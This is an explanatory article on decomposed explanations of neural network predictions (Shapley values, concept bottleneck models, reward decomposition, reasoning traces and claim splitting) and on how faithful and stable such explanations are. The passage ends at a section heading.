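# Decomposed explanations of neural network predictions for end users

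## What is a decomposed explanation?

A decomposed explanation shows the user a machine-learning model's output together with the intermediate parts behind it. These parts may be the contribution of each input, the properties the model detected, the goals it weighed, or the reasoning steps it generated. An answer-only display shows only the output. Most research on decomposed explanations belongs to explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), which develops methods for making model outputs understandable to people.

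Decomposed explanations are needed because of how neural networks work. A network receives its input as numbers, such as the brightness values of a photograph's pixels, and passes them through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer, or neuron, multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function and passes the result on. In a network that sorts pictures, the last layer typically holds one score for each possible answer, and the network outputs the answer with the highest score. An automatic training process sets the weights, often millions or billions of them, by adjusting them until the outputs on example data are mostly right.

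Anyone with access to a network can print every number it computes between input and output, but those numbers explain very little. As Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* put it in 2023, researchers know the arithmetic exactly but not why it produces the behaviour they see. Researchers long found single neurons discouraging to study because many respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model reacted both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. But Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to a language model's output and found that it adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and argues that researchers can now understand most neurons even in very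 large models. Both results help specialists with specialist tools, but a nurse or a loan applicant would still learn nothing from a column of neuron values. Someone has to choose a few quantities, name them and display them.

### One bird, two displays

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) asked online participants to sort photographs of small brown birds into two species, Le Conte's sparrow and Savannah sparrow. Some participants saw an answer-only display, which showed the photograph and a label such as "Savannah sparrow". Others saw the label with six boxes, one for each feature: a warm-coloured eyebrow, a warm-coloured chest, plain sides, a crested head, a white throat and a striped chest. A box was blue if the model had detected the feature and grey if it had not.

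A user who does not know sparrows can only believe or ignore the label on its own, but can check the boxes against the photograph. If the box for the striped chest is grey and the photograph plainly shows stripes, the user has found a specific mistake and has a reason to doubt the label.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) compares a model that gives only its output to a terse adviser. A doctoral student asks where to submit a paper, and the adviser names one conference. The advice may be good, but the student cannot combine it with what she knows herself. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about fraud detection, where a yes or no leaves out the factors behind the answer and the model's confidence in it.

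### Four kinds of parts

Input contributions divide a prediction among the pieces of the input, so part of a credit score might come from the applicant's debt ratio and part from late payments. Concepts are properties that people have names for and that a model detects while making its prediction, such as the striped chest. Goals are the separate objectives that a system weighs when it chooses an action. For example, a route planner could show how much travel time and fuel use each counted for or against each road. Steps or claims are statements that lead to an answer or form parts of it, and a reader can check them one at a time.

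Input contributions have had the most attention. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 97 user studies, in which input contributions were the most frequent type of explanation. Work on steps and claims has grown with large language models, the programs behind chatbots.

*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an explanation whose parts are claims. Its fact-checking system received a one-sentence claim that the General Agreement on Trade in Services is a treaty, that it is meant to bring services under multilateral trade rules, and that every member of the World Trade Organization belongs to it. The system split the sentence into these three facts, retrieved documents for each one, and judged each one separately. A user could see how the claim was divided or read the evidence for a single fact.

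In a chatbot, the steps usually come from the reasoning trace, the text that a language model generates before its final answer. Users may see the trace itself or a shortened rewrite called a reasoning summary. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, distinguish the trace from the form in which users see it and compare six such forms. These include the answer alone, a plain chain of steps, a plan followed by its execution, and a series of subproblems solved in order. All six led to the same correct answer on the study's problems, so the division into parts was partly a matter of presentation.

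### Parts from the calculation and parts from afterwards

The sparrow display comes from a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts concepts and then computes its answer from those concepts alone. The six boxes are therefore stages in the calculation. Some participants could also change the boxes, which is called an intervention. When a user switches "striped chest" from grey to blue, the model recomputes the label from the corrected set.

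Many other displays rely on a second procedure, run after the model is trained. For instance, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016 fits a small linear model to the large model's behaviour around one input and shows the user the small model's weights. XAI researchers call these explanations post-hoc and reserve "intrinsic" for models that are interpretable by design. Haag (2026) uses the same distinction in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*.

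Post-hoc methods let developers keep an opaque model without losing predictive performance, an advantage Lipton acknowledged. They also make it easier to produce a convincing explanation that is wrong. In Lipton's example, one model chooses actions in a game and a second model explains them. The second model was trained to imitate explanations that human players had given, so its explanations could sound right and still misdescribe why the first model chose an action.

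A decomposed explanation may lack faithfulness, the degree to which its displayed parts reflect what determined the output. A reasoning trace is not necessarily faithful just because the model produces it before the answer. The trace may well influence the answer, but the answer can also depend on factors that never appear in the trace. Lim and colleagues therefore do not treat traces as records of a model's internal computation, and study only whether people can use them.

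### Lipton's decomposability

The demand that each component make sense by itself is older than most of these displays. Lipton complained in 2016 that researchers called models interpretable without defining the term, and he separated several of its meanings. A model is simulatable if a person can work through all of it in a reasonable time. It has algorithmic transparency if people understand the training procedure, for example because they can prove that training will converge to a unique solution. Decomposability, the notion in between, requires an intuitive explanation for every input, parameter and calculation. A decision tree meets this requirement if each branching point corresponds to a plain description, such as all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. Lipton connected the idea to what Lou and colleagues had called intelligibility in 2012.

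*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a broad review of the field, repeats the definition almost unchanged. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses the term, along with simulatability and algorithmic transparency, to sort the models it compares.

Lipton attached two warnings. First, the inputs themselves must be intelligible, which rules out models that use anonymous or heavily engineered features. Second, a part that is easy to read can still be easy to misinterpret. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Someone who sees only the vaccination weight could draw exactly the wrong conclusion from it.

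Decomposability is a property of a model, whereas a decomposed explanation is shown to a user beside one output. A model that isn't fully decomposable can still provide such an explanation. In the model that Bogani and colleagues built, a deep network turns the photograph into numbers, six small classifiers turn those numbers into concepts, and a simple logistic regression turns the concepts into a label. Only the last stage comes close to Lipton's standard. The user still gets six intelligible parts, but the explanation doesn't show how the model detected, or failed to detect, the stripes.

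### What the studies measure

Experiments on these displays measure at least six outcomes, and a display can improve one while leaving another unchanged or making it worse.

| Outcome | What participants do | What researchers score |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model | Guess the model's output for a given input | Matches with the model, whether or not the model is right |
| Spotting a wrong part | Point to the part that contains the error (error localization) | Correct hits, and false alarms, meaning reports of errors where there are none |
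| Deciding correctly | Give their own final answer | Matches with the truth |
| Relying appropriately | Accept or override the model's output | Over-reliance (accepting wrong output) and under-reliance (rejecting correct output) |
| Feeling trust | Rate statements about the system | The ratings |
| Spending effort | Rate the mental demand, often on a workload questionnaire called NASA-TLX, or work while a clock runs | Cognitive load, or time |

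Researchers sometimes use the same word for different things. "Understanding" can mean that people pass a test about the model or that they say they understand it, and Rong and colleagues note that the two often disagree. "Trust" is just as ambiguous, because many studies infer it from how often participants agree with the model. It is clearer to use "trust" for the attitude and "reliance" for the behaviour, as He and colleagues do.

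The sparrow study used photographs selected so that the model labelled eight out of every ten correctly. A participant who copied every label would therefore decide correctly 80% of the time and never reject a correct output, but would also accept every wrong label, whatever the boxes showed. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish this participant from one who examined each bird and made two mistakes in every ten.

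The outcomes can also diverge for a more basic reason. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) reviewed 32 papers, and every quantitative behavioural measure of understanding they knew of concerned the right answer, the model's answer, or whether the model is wrong. They argued formally that an explanation derived from the model can teach people about the model's answers, but cannot improve their grasp of the right answer or of the model's errors unless they have some relevant knowledge of their own. The striped-chest box is useful to a person who can recognise stripes in the photograph. If only an ornithologist could see the feature, a lay user might learn to predict the model's label perfectly from the boxes and still not know when to reject it.

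### Why the comparison condition matters

Studies also differ in their comparison groups. People who see an answer with its parts may do better than people with no AI simply because the model's answers are good. To isolate the effect of the parts, a study needs a comparison group that sees the same answers without them. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) similarly defines the behavioural value of an explanation as the average difference in people's accuracy with and without it.

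The choice of comparison group can change the conclusion. Haag pooled 33 studies of classification tasks and expressed the results as standardized mean differences, the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People who received AI answers with explanations outperformed unaided people by 0.52, a moderate effect. They outperformed people who received AI answers alone by only 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.16. In the studies with a low risk of bias, this second advantage was 0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two comparisons draw on partly different experiments, so subtracting one figure from the other would be a mistake. Haag's pool also includes explanations that cite similar examples or show what would have changed the output, which are not decompositions in the sense used here. A study that reports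 only the first comparison could easily lead readers to attribute the benefit of the AI's answer to the explanation.

Bogani and colleagues used four groups to separate the effects of each part: no AI, the label only, the label with concepts, and the label with concepts that participants could change. They point out that an earlier study of dermatology experts (Furby and colleagues, 2025) gave every participant the full interactive version. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether the experts benefited from the model's label, from seeing the concepts or from being able to correct them.

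Anyone deciding whether to show users the parts of an explanation first needs to know whether seeing them helps people understand the model better, both on a test and in their own opinion. They also need to know whether users can judge a single part, spotting a wrong one without flagging correct ones, and whether users make better decisions as a result. Finally, they need to know how much effort the detail takes to read, how much work the display takes to build, and what the detail reveals about the model.

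## How is a prediction divided into parts?

A prediction can be divided into contributions, concepts, goals or claims, each by a different procedure. Every procedure requires someone to choose what counts as one part, and another reasonable choice would give the user a different explanation of the same output.

### Sharing out a score among the inputs

Many displays of contributions use the Shapley value, a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) based an explanation method called SHAP on this rule. In SHAP, the members are the input features, and the proceeds are the difference between the model's output for one person and what Lundberg and Lee call the base value, the model's average output when no information about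 that person is available.

Suppose a bank's model uses only two features, debt and late payments, to estimate the risk that an applicant will not repay a loan.

| Features known | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 |
| Debt only | 0.50 |
| Late payments only | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.75 |

The two features together raise the estimated risk by 0.45, from 0.30 to 0.75. Debt's share of this increase depends on which feature is added first. Adding debt first raises the risk by 0.20, from 0.30 to 0.50, while adding it after late payments raises the risk by 0.30, from 0.45 to 0.75. Debt's Shapley value is the average of these two increases, 0.25. Late payments add 0.15 when they come first and 0.25 when they come second, so their Shapley value is 0.20. The two Shapley values add up to the full increase of 0.45.

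For any number of features n, the contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The second bracket is the change that feature i makes when it joins the set. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features there are two orderings, so each step gets a weight of one half, as in the loan example.

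The user usually sees a bar for each feature. The longest bar is conventionally at the top, and the sign shows whether the feature raised or lowered the output (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025, *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*).

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The contributions and the base value must sum to the model's output, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of other features. This result depends on choices a developer could change, namely the list of features, the way unknown features are treated, and the limit of one number per feature.

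#### The interaction

Debt alone adds 0.20 to the risk and late payments alone add 0.15, for a total of 0.35. The remaining 0.10 appears only when both are present. The Shapley value gives half of it to each feature, so debt gets 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 and late payments get 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20. Splitting it equally is a sensible convention, but nothing in the model ties either half to a particular feature. The bank could just as accurately show three bars: 0.20 for debt, 0.15 for late payments and 0.10 for the combination.

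The two-bar version also doesn't show whether debt and late payments interact. A second model could give a risk of 0.55 with debt alone and 0.50 with late payments alone, and otherwise match the first. In that model, debt adds 0.25 and late payments add 0.20 in either order, so there is no interaction. An applicant would see the same two bars from both models.

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, developed a family of explanations that starts with ordinary Shapley values, then adds contributions for pairs of features, then for triples, and so on until the list describes the model's output completely. The full list quickly becomes unreadable. Ten features have 45 pairs, so a bar chart of only single features and pairs would need 55 bars. Bordt and von Luxburg also examined a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees)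 on an income-prediction task and found that it relied on combinations of many features at once, so stopping at pairs may not be enough.

Interactions can also be negative, for instance when two features carry much the same information. *InstaSHAP* (2025) distinguishes this redundancy from synergy, in which features together add more than the sum of their separate effects. The Shapley value splits both kinds of interaction evenly among the features involved, so a user who sees only the final bars cannot tell which occurred.

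#### What "unknown" means

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so computing v(S) requires substitute values for the inputs outside S. KernelSHAP, a common method for estimating SHAP values, draws these values from a background sample of other people and averages the model's outputs. "Debt unknown" therefore means debt typical of the background sample, not zero debt, so an applicant would be wrong to read the 0.25 bar as the reduction in risk from paying off the debt.

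Contributions also depend on the choice of background. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that a feature's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the background average. Someone with exactly average debt gets a contribution of zero for debt, however heavily the model relies on it. If the bank changed the background from all applicants to approved applicants, who might owe less on average, the same person would get a positive contribution for debt.

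The substitute values can also either respect or ignore the links between features. Bordt and von Luxburg distinguish an observational version, which averages over people who resemble the applicant on the known features, from an interventional version, which sets the known features and draws the rest independently of them. Suppose a model uses only debt, and people with late payments tend to have high debts. The interventional version gives late payments a contribution of zero, because changing them never changes the output. The observational version gives them a positive contribution, because a record of late payments makes high debt more likely. The observational version describes the population better, but an applicant who wants to know what the bank's model did with the application probably wants the interventional version, which describes the model better.

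#### The list of features

A feature's importance in an explanation can depend on how its values are grouped, such as whether age is given in years or as a range like "below 50". Hwang and colleagues grouped age into 12 equal ranges before running SHAP, without changing the trained income model. For one person in US census data, age fell from the most important feature to the fifth. In some cases it moved by as many as 20 places. Merging the White and Asian categories, or the White and Black categories, could bring the importance of race close to zero. A lender could therefore choose a grouping that hides how much its model relies on a feature such as age or race.

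A follow-up, *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026), found a milder effect on rankings. Patel trained a random forest on an older census dataset, froze it, and used KernelSHAP to explain its output for 120 people with six different groupings of age. KernelSHAP relies on random sampling, so Patel first measured how much the contributions varied when only the random seed changed. Age's contribution varied more than this under all six groupings. However, the predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people, and the order of the features barely changed, with the top three typically staying the same.

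The two results are compatible, because they come from different models and datasets, and Hwang and colleagues were partly looking for cases in which the ranking does not hold. Patel also shows that, for KernelSHAP, the grouping is mathematically the same as leaving the model unchanged and replacing each person's age with the middle of their range. With three equal ranges, the calculation treats anyone younger than about 41 as 29. The new contribution is a correct answer to a slightly different question, but the user has no way of knowing that the question changed.

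Features can also be too fine. Many models receive occupation as a row of yes-or-no columns, one for each job. Patel's forest received 106 columns for 12 features that a person would recognise, and a display with one bar per column would have given occupation 15 bars. Patel computed contributions for the 12 features instead. Another remedy is to add up the contributions of related columns, as Hwang and colleagues did for race.

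#### Computing it

The number of feature sets doubles with each added feature, from 4 sets for 2 features to 4,096 for 12 and more than a billion for 30. KernelSHAP evaluates only a sample of the sets and fits the contributions to the results by weighted linear regression. With Patel's settings of 1,500 sampled sets and 40 background people, one explanation still required 60,000 runs of the model and took about 2.5 seconds.

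A photograph has too many pixels to compute a contribution for each one, so developers group neighbouring pixels into patches (superpixels) and compute one contribution for each patch. LIME, a 2016 method from Ribeiro and colleagues that fits a small linear model around one input, uses such patches. It treats a patch as missing by filling it with the average colour of nearby pixels. The user sees the photograph with the influential patches highlighted. Developers also have to choose where the patch boundaries fall and which colour represents a missing patch.

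### Building concepts into a network

A concept bottleneck model joins two functions:

y = f(g(x))

The input x might be the pixels of a photograph. The first function, g, turns them into a short list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each concept. The second function, f, computes the answer y from that list alone.

The second function, f, is often a simple weighted sum. A simplified sparrow model might start with a score of −1, add 2 if g detects a striped chest, and subtract 1 if g detects a warm-coloured chest. The model labels the bird a Savannah sparrow if the score is positive and a Le Conte's sparrow if it is negative. A bird with stripes and no warm colour scores 1, so the model labels it a Savannah sparrow. If g misses the stripes, the same bird scores −1 and gets the wrong label. After an intervention, the program only has to run f again.

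To train such a model, developers need examples labeled with both the right answer and the right value of every concept. Bogani and colleagues describe three ways of using these examples. In independent training, developers train the two functions separately, so f can learn from the annotators' concept labels without exposure to g's mistakes. In sequential training, they train g first and then train f on g's output. If g often misses crests, f can learn to give crests little weight. In joint training, they train both functions at once to reduce errors in the concepts and in the answers. Training for correct answers can then distort the concept values. This is one source of leakage, in which a concept value contains information that its name does not cover.

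Bogani and colleagues trained their two functions independently. For the bird model, they trained g on 28,470 concept labels, the equivalent of six labels on each of 4,745 photographs. After that, f needed only 51 photographs of sparrows. They built a second model the same way to detect fraudulent emails, using 6,384 concept labels for g and 551 emails for f. On examples outside the training data, the bird model was right 81.4% of the time and the email model 92.3%. Almost all of the labelling went into the concepts, which makes these models laborious to build for a new task.

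The researchers also chose the concepts. They picked six of the bird dataset's many annotated features, three typical of each species, to limit participants' mental effort, and renamed some to avoid confusion. Choosing a different six would have changed the explanation and, for some birds, probably the label.

Some concepts are also vague. The email model's concepts included "time pressure" and "operational tone", and two careful readers could disagree about whether an email has an operational tone. The display still shows each concept as either detected or not. The coloured boxes also don't show how much weight f gives to each concept, so a user can see that the model detected a white throat but not whether this affected the prediction.

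### Naming a network's directions afterwards

Developers can look for concepts inside a network that is already trained. An early example is *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018), which covers networks that recognise scenes and objects.

Just before its final layer, such a network summarises the picture as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. The final layer has a list of weights for each possible answer. These weights define a direction in the same space, and the answer's score depends on how far the point lies along that direction. Zhou and colleagues found a direction for each of 660 concepts, such as "hedge" or "sofa", by training a small classifier for each concept on pictures in which people had outlined the objects and their parts.

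The procedure rebuilds the direction of an answer, such as "topiary garden", from concept directions. At each step, it adds the concept that leaves the smallest remainder. Whatever the chosen concepts don't account for stays in the explanation as a residual. Multiplying each piece by the numbers that represent a particular picture splits the score into a contribution from each concept.

For one picture that the network labelled a topiary garden, hedge contributed 20.99% of the score, palm 7.57%, tail 6.60%, brush 5.72%, sculpture 5.17%, sheep 4.53% and flower 3.44%. The residual was 45.97%. The user sees the main concepts with their percentages, and a heatmap for each showing where in the picture its contribution came from. Tail and sheep would make sense in a garden if the hedges were shaped like animals.

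The residual in this display shows users that almost half of the score does not come from any named concept. A concept bottleneck model has no residual, because f can only use the named concepts, but developers must build the network around those concepts from the start.

The named share still depends partly on the method. Zhou and colleagues allowed a concept to count only in favour of an answer, because people find "not a sofa" harder to interpret than "sofa". Concept directions also overlap, so the share that goes to "hedge" depends on whether a related concept is already in the set. The classifiers that supplied the directions made mistakes too. Their mean average precision, a measure of detection quality with a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.625 to 0.804 across four networks. The method also needs concept labels, which it takes from an existing collection, so a hospital that wanted medical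 concepts would need its own collection.

### Keeping the goals apart

Some programs, called agents, learn to act by trial and error. An agent takes actions in a game or another environment, receives numerical rewards, and gradually comes to choose actions that lead to more reward. Many agents learn a function Q(s,a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in situation s, and then take the action with the highest Q. A user who sees only that one action has a Q of 2 and another −2 knows which one the agent will choose but not why.

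Reward decomposition keeps different kinds of reward separate throughout the learning. The designer lists the kinds in advance, and the agent learns one function Q_c for each kind c. The total is their sum:

Q(s,a) = Σ Q_c(s,a)

Suppose a game agent can go left or right, gains points for reaching targets and loses them for taking damage.

| Action | Points | Damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | +8 | −10 | −2 |
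| Right | +3 | −1 | +2 |

The agent goes right because that action scores 2 and the alternative scores −2. The separate columns show that going right gives up 5 points but avoids 9 points of damage, for a net gain of 4.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that plays a simple strategy game and predicts six kinds of reward separately, each with its own neural network. The rewards include damage to enemy forts and the destruction of friendly ones. The agent trained on 30,000 games. At every decision it had to attack one of four areas of the map, so a full explanation of one decision took 24 bars, one for each kind of reward under each possible attack. Researchers had used this method, called reward decomposition, to speed up learning since 2003, and Erwig and colleagues proposed using it for explanation in 2018.

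These bars are stages in the calculation, because the agent adds them up to choose its action. They are also forecasts that can be wrong. In Anderson and colleagues' game, the bars for harm to friendly forts were strongly negative even for many attacks on enemies, although the trained agent appeared never to attack a friendly fort unless it had no alternative. This happened because the training method estimates the value of the agent's behaviour during training, when the agent still makes many random moves, some of which hit friendly forts. The finished agent had largely stopped making such moves, but its estimates still included their effects. This would have been very hard to notice from a single total per action.

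The designer's list of rewards determines what a user can find out. Anderson and colleagues counted damage to a fort and its destruction as separate kinds of reward. Merging them would have halved the number of bars without changing the total reward. If the designer in the left-or-right example had recorded only a net score, the user would see −2 and 2 but not the trade-off behind them.

The network that produces each bar is also opaque. The display shows that the agent predicts 10 points of damage on the left, but not which objects on the map led to that prediction. Anderson and colleagues therefore made heatmaps for the individual bars, in effect using input contributions to explain each part of an explanation by goals. They changed one property of an object, for example by turning a friend into an enemy or altering its health by 30%, and measured how much the bar moved.

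### Steps in a reasoning trace

A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens, each of which depends on the text so far, so a reasoning trace becomes part of the input for the answer. Developers can influence how the text is organised through their instructions, and many recent models generate a trace without being instructed to because their training encourages it.

Lim and colleagues sorted 25 methods into nine groups by the structure a user would see. A small problem from their instructions to the model can illustrate several of these groups: Elsa has 5 apples, Anna has 2 more, and the question is how many they have together.

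| Format | How developers obtain it | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chain | Ask the model to think step by step | Anna has 5 + 2 = 7 apples. Together they have 5 + 7 = 12. |
| Plan and execution | Ask for a plan first, then for the solution | Plan: find Anna's number, then add. Execution: 7, then 12. |
| Sub-questions | Ask for a list of smaller questions, then have the model answer them in order | How many does Anna have? 7. How many do they have together? 12. |
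| Majority vote | Generate several chains and keep the most common answer | One chain, with the share of chains that agree |
| Template | Retrieve a general solution pattern and fill it in | The pattern "find the second amount, then add both", followed by the numbers |

The developer's program controls more of the process in the sub-question format than in the other formats. It sends each question to the model separately, together with the earlier answers, so the model has the 7 in its input when it works out the 12. Lim and colleagues kept at most six sub-questions per problem. Other methods arrange the reasoning as a tree or mix it with actions such as searches. In one group of methods, the model does its intermediate work in lists of numbers instead of words, so there are no steps to display.

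The model generates a new text for each format instead of rearranging a fixed line of reasoning. Lim and colleagues tried 140 candidate problems, and the model solved only 27 of them in all six formats. This figure doesn't measure how often the format changes the answer, because some of the other 113 problems may have been too hard in any format. Still, it means a developer can't assume that switching from a chain to a plan won't change the answer.

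The boundaries between steps are a matter of style. The apples problem has two steps if each addition gets its own line and one step if both are on one line. The network runs the same kind of calculation for every token and has no separate operation for starting a step.

### Splitting a finished answer into claims

Claim splitting breaks a chatbot's finished answer, which may contain dozens of statements, into a list of claims. The method uses only the answer's text, so the list shows what the answer asserts but not how the model arrived at it.

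A language model usually splits the answer into claims, and it need not be the model that wrote the answer. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) prints the instructions for this step in full. Each claim must be checkable by itself. The model must split "A and B" into two claims when one half could be right and the other wrong. It must keep dates, quantities and negations, and it must add no facts. Following a second set of instructions, a model then labels each claim as supported by the retrieved documents, contradicted by them, or impossible to settle from them. The user might see the original answer with each claim coloured by its label.

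*CREDENCE* (2026) sets four requirements for a good split. Each claim should make only one assertion, the claims together should cover the whole sentence, every person or thing in the sentence should appear in at least one claim, and no two claims should repeat each other. Even examples meant to show how to split a sentence can break these rules. *DxHF* (2025), which describes a tool for people who compare chatbot answers, splits a sample sentence about what a driver needs to do into four claims. One is that the driver must have his or her own ideas about what to do, and another is that the driver must have ideas about what to do, so a user who checks both does the same work twice.

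Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, checked by hand how well a recent model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, splits answers into claims. Two of them read 410 claims from 15 responses about people, chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Of these claims, 409 were true to the response they came from, and 397 could be understood without further context. Making a claim self-contained mostly means replacing words like "he" or "it" with a name. The model left out only 3 claims.

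This is a strong result for a small sample, but the researchers were checking their own procedure, and the responses covered well-documented topics. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) used a stricter design for a similar check, in which the annotators did not know which of four methods had produced each split. Claims among the 409 can also match the response and still be false, because a good splitter copies the response's mistakes.

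The number of claims found in an answer depends on the model that splits it. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), six models extracted claims from articles, and their averages ranged from 13.95 claims per article for Gemma-27b to 22.44 for GPT-4o. The wording of the instructions also matters. *CREDENCE* gave all its models the same instructions because earlier, model-specific instructions had created gaps of up to 0.14 on a 0-to-1 measure of splitting quality.

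The size of the parts affects how reliable the answer looks. *Averaging Bias* (2026) found close to five claims per sentence in two collections of summaries, and it counts a sentence as faithful to its source only if every claim in it is supported. Under that kind of rule, one wrong date makes an otherwise correct sentence count as wrong. When Bouchard and colleagues graded short biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, about 72% of the claims were correct, but only 46% of the sentences were. Part of the gap may exist because they removed opinions from the claims but left them in the sentences. A display that reports the share of correct parts could still make the same biography look mostly right or mostly wrong, depending on whether it counts claims or sentences.

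Smaller parts are easier to judge. When Bouchard and colleagues had a second model regrade samples of the results, the two models agreed on 89% to 92% of the claims and 82% to 85% of the sentences. But a split can be too fine. Their splitter extracted the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor from a sentence that listed her work as a comedian, writer, presenter, actress and singer. One of their methods checks a claim by turning it into a question, asking a model that question several times, and seeing whether the answers agree. "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has five correct answers, so the model's answers can differ even when they are all correct. The full sentence gives a better question because only the complete list answers it.

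There may be no single best size for the parts. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that their size affects how accurately a program verifies the claims, but that no one size helps every verifier. Bouchard and colleagues suggest trying parts larger than a claim but smaller than a sentence, because an earlier study had more success with the question method using somewhat larger parts.

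## Do the displayed parts match what the network computed?

The displayed parts sometimes match what the network computed, but users can rarely tell from the display alone. A part can be wrong about the world and still be faithful to the model. In the sparrow display, a grey "striped chest" box beside a striped bird is wrong about the bird but faithful, because the model computed its label as if there were no stripes. A statement can also be true of the bird but have had no effect on the label. Users can spot the wrong box by looking at the photograph, but they can't tell from it which true statements the model used.

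### One prediction, several rankings

Two contribution methods may give different main reasons for the same loan refusal. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 of them had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

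The team then compared six methods using rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods rank the features in the same order, around 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed. For a neural network that predicted the risk scores of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative correlations for several defendants. Agreement depended heavily on the data. On photographs divided into patches, LIME and KernelSHAP had a correlation of 0.90, while two methods that score single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

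Recent studies still find large disagreements between explanation methods. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) studied models that detect attacks in computer-network traffic. On one fixed neural network, the LIME and SHAP feature rankings had a correlation of −0.137.

*Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (2026), a pilot study, applied three explanation methods to a network that looks for parasites in blood smears. It measured how much the highlighted regions overlapped, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). The average was 0.58, but one image scored only 0.29. On that image, Grad-CAM, which draws a heatmap from a network's internal layers, highlighted a staining flaw at the edge; LIME highlighted the body of the parasite; and SHAP assigned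 small amounts of credit across the picture. A technician would probably trust the detection after seeing only the LIME map, but reject it after seeing only the Grad-CAM map. The pilot's procedure sends such images to a person for review, which seems sensible.

#### Disagreement is not always error

Two methods can disagree because they measure different things. For example, interventional and observational SHAP can give late payments different contributions, and both can be correct. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between comparable methods to how they treat missing features and interactions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore recommends checking that two methods explain the same output, use the same features and handle missing features in the same way before calling their disagreement a conflict.

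Agreement between methods can mislead for the same reason. El-Mahmoud and colleagues also compared two methods that measure contributions against a reference input, and the two methods' results had a correlation above 0.91 on three of four datasets. Both methods used the same rule to choose the reference, which explains part of the agreement. If the reference is a poor choice, both will be wrong in the same direction.

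None of this helps an applicant who sees one bar chart with no note on how the bank made it.

#### Running the same method twice

Some disagreement is noise, because SHAP uses a random background sample and a second run can give a different answer. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran SHAP five times on the same trained network and applicants, with 100 background people each time. On one large credit dataset, the top feature differed in 42.9% of the pairs of runs. On a smaller credit dataset and a diabetes dataset, the usual top feature stayed on top in 96–97% of runs.

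Even on the smaller credit dataset, the rest of the ranking could change between runs. For one loan that the model confidently refused, the first run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while the second ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest. An applicant who wanted to improve her chances would get entirely different advice from the two runs. Replacing the random sample with a summary of typical people made the reruns much more alike. However, the top three features then often differed from those computed with the full training data, so a stable explanation can still be a poor estimate of the intended quantity.

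#### Turning the bars into sentences

Errors can also arise when a language model rewrites contributions as prose. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) studied a credit model that combined four sets of decision trees with a neural network. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features but ranked them differently. The researchers averaged the two sets of scores and had a small language model write a short rationale from the top four factors. In the case they audited, the rationale described three factors as raising the risk when their contributions lowered it. This is one case, and the language model had only 2.7 billion parameters, so a current model may well copy the signs correctly. But the rationale read well, and a loan officer without the original numbers could not have noticed the reversal. Pratama and Tseng recommend checking the generated text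 against the contributions.

### What a concept score can carry besides its name

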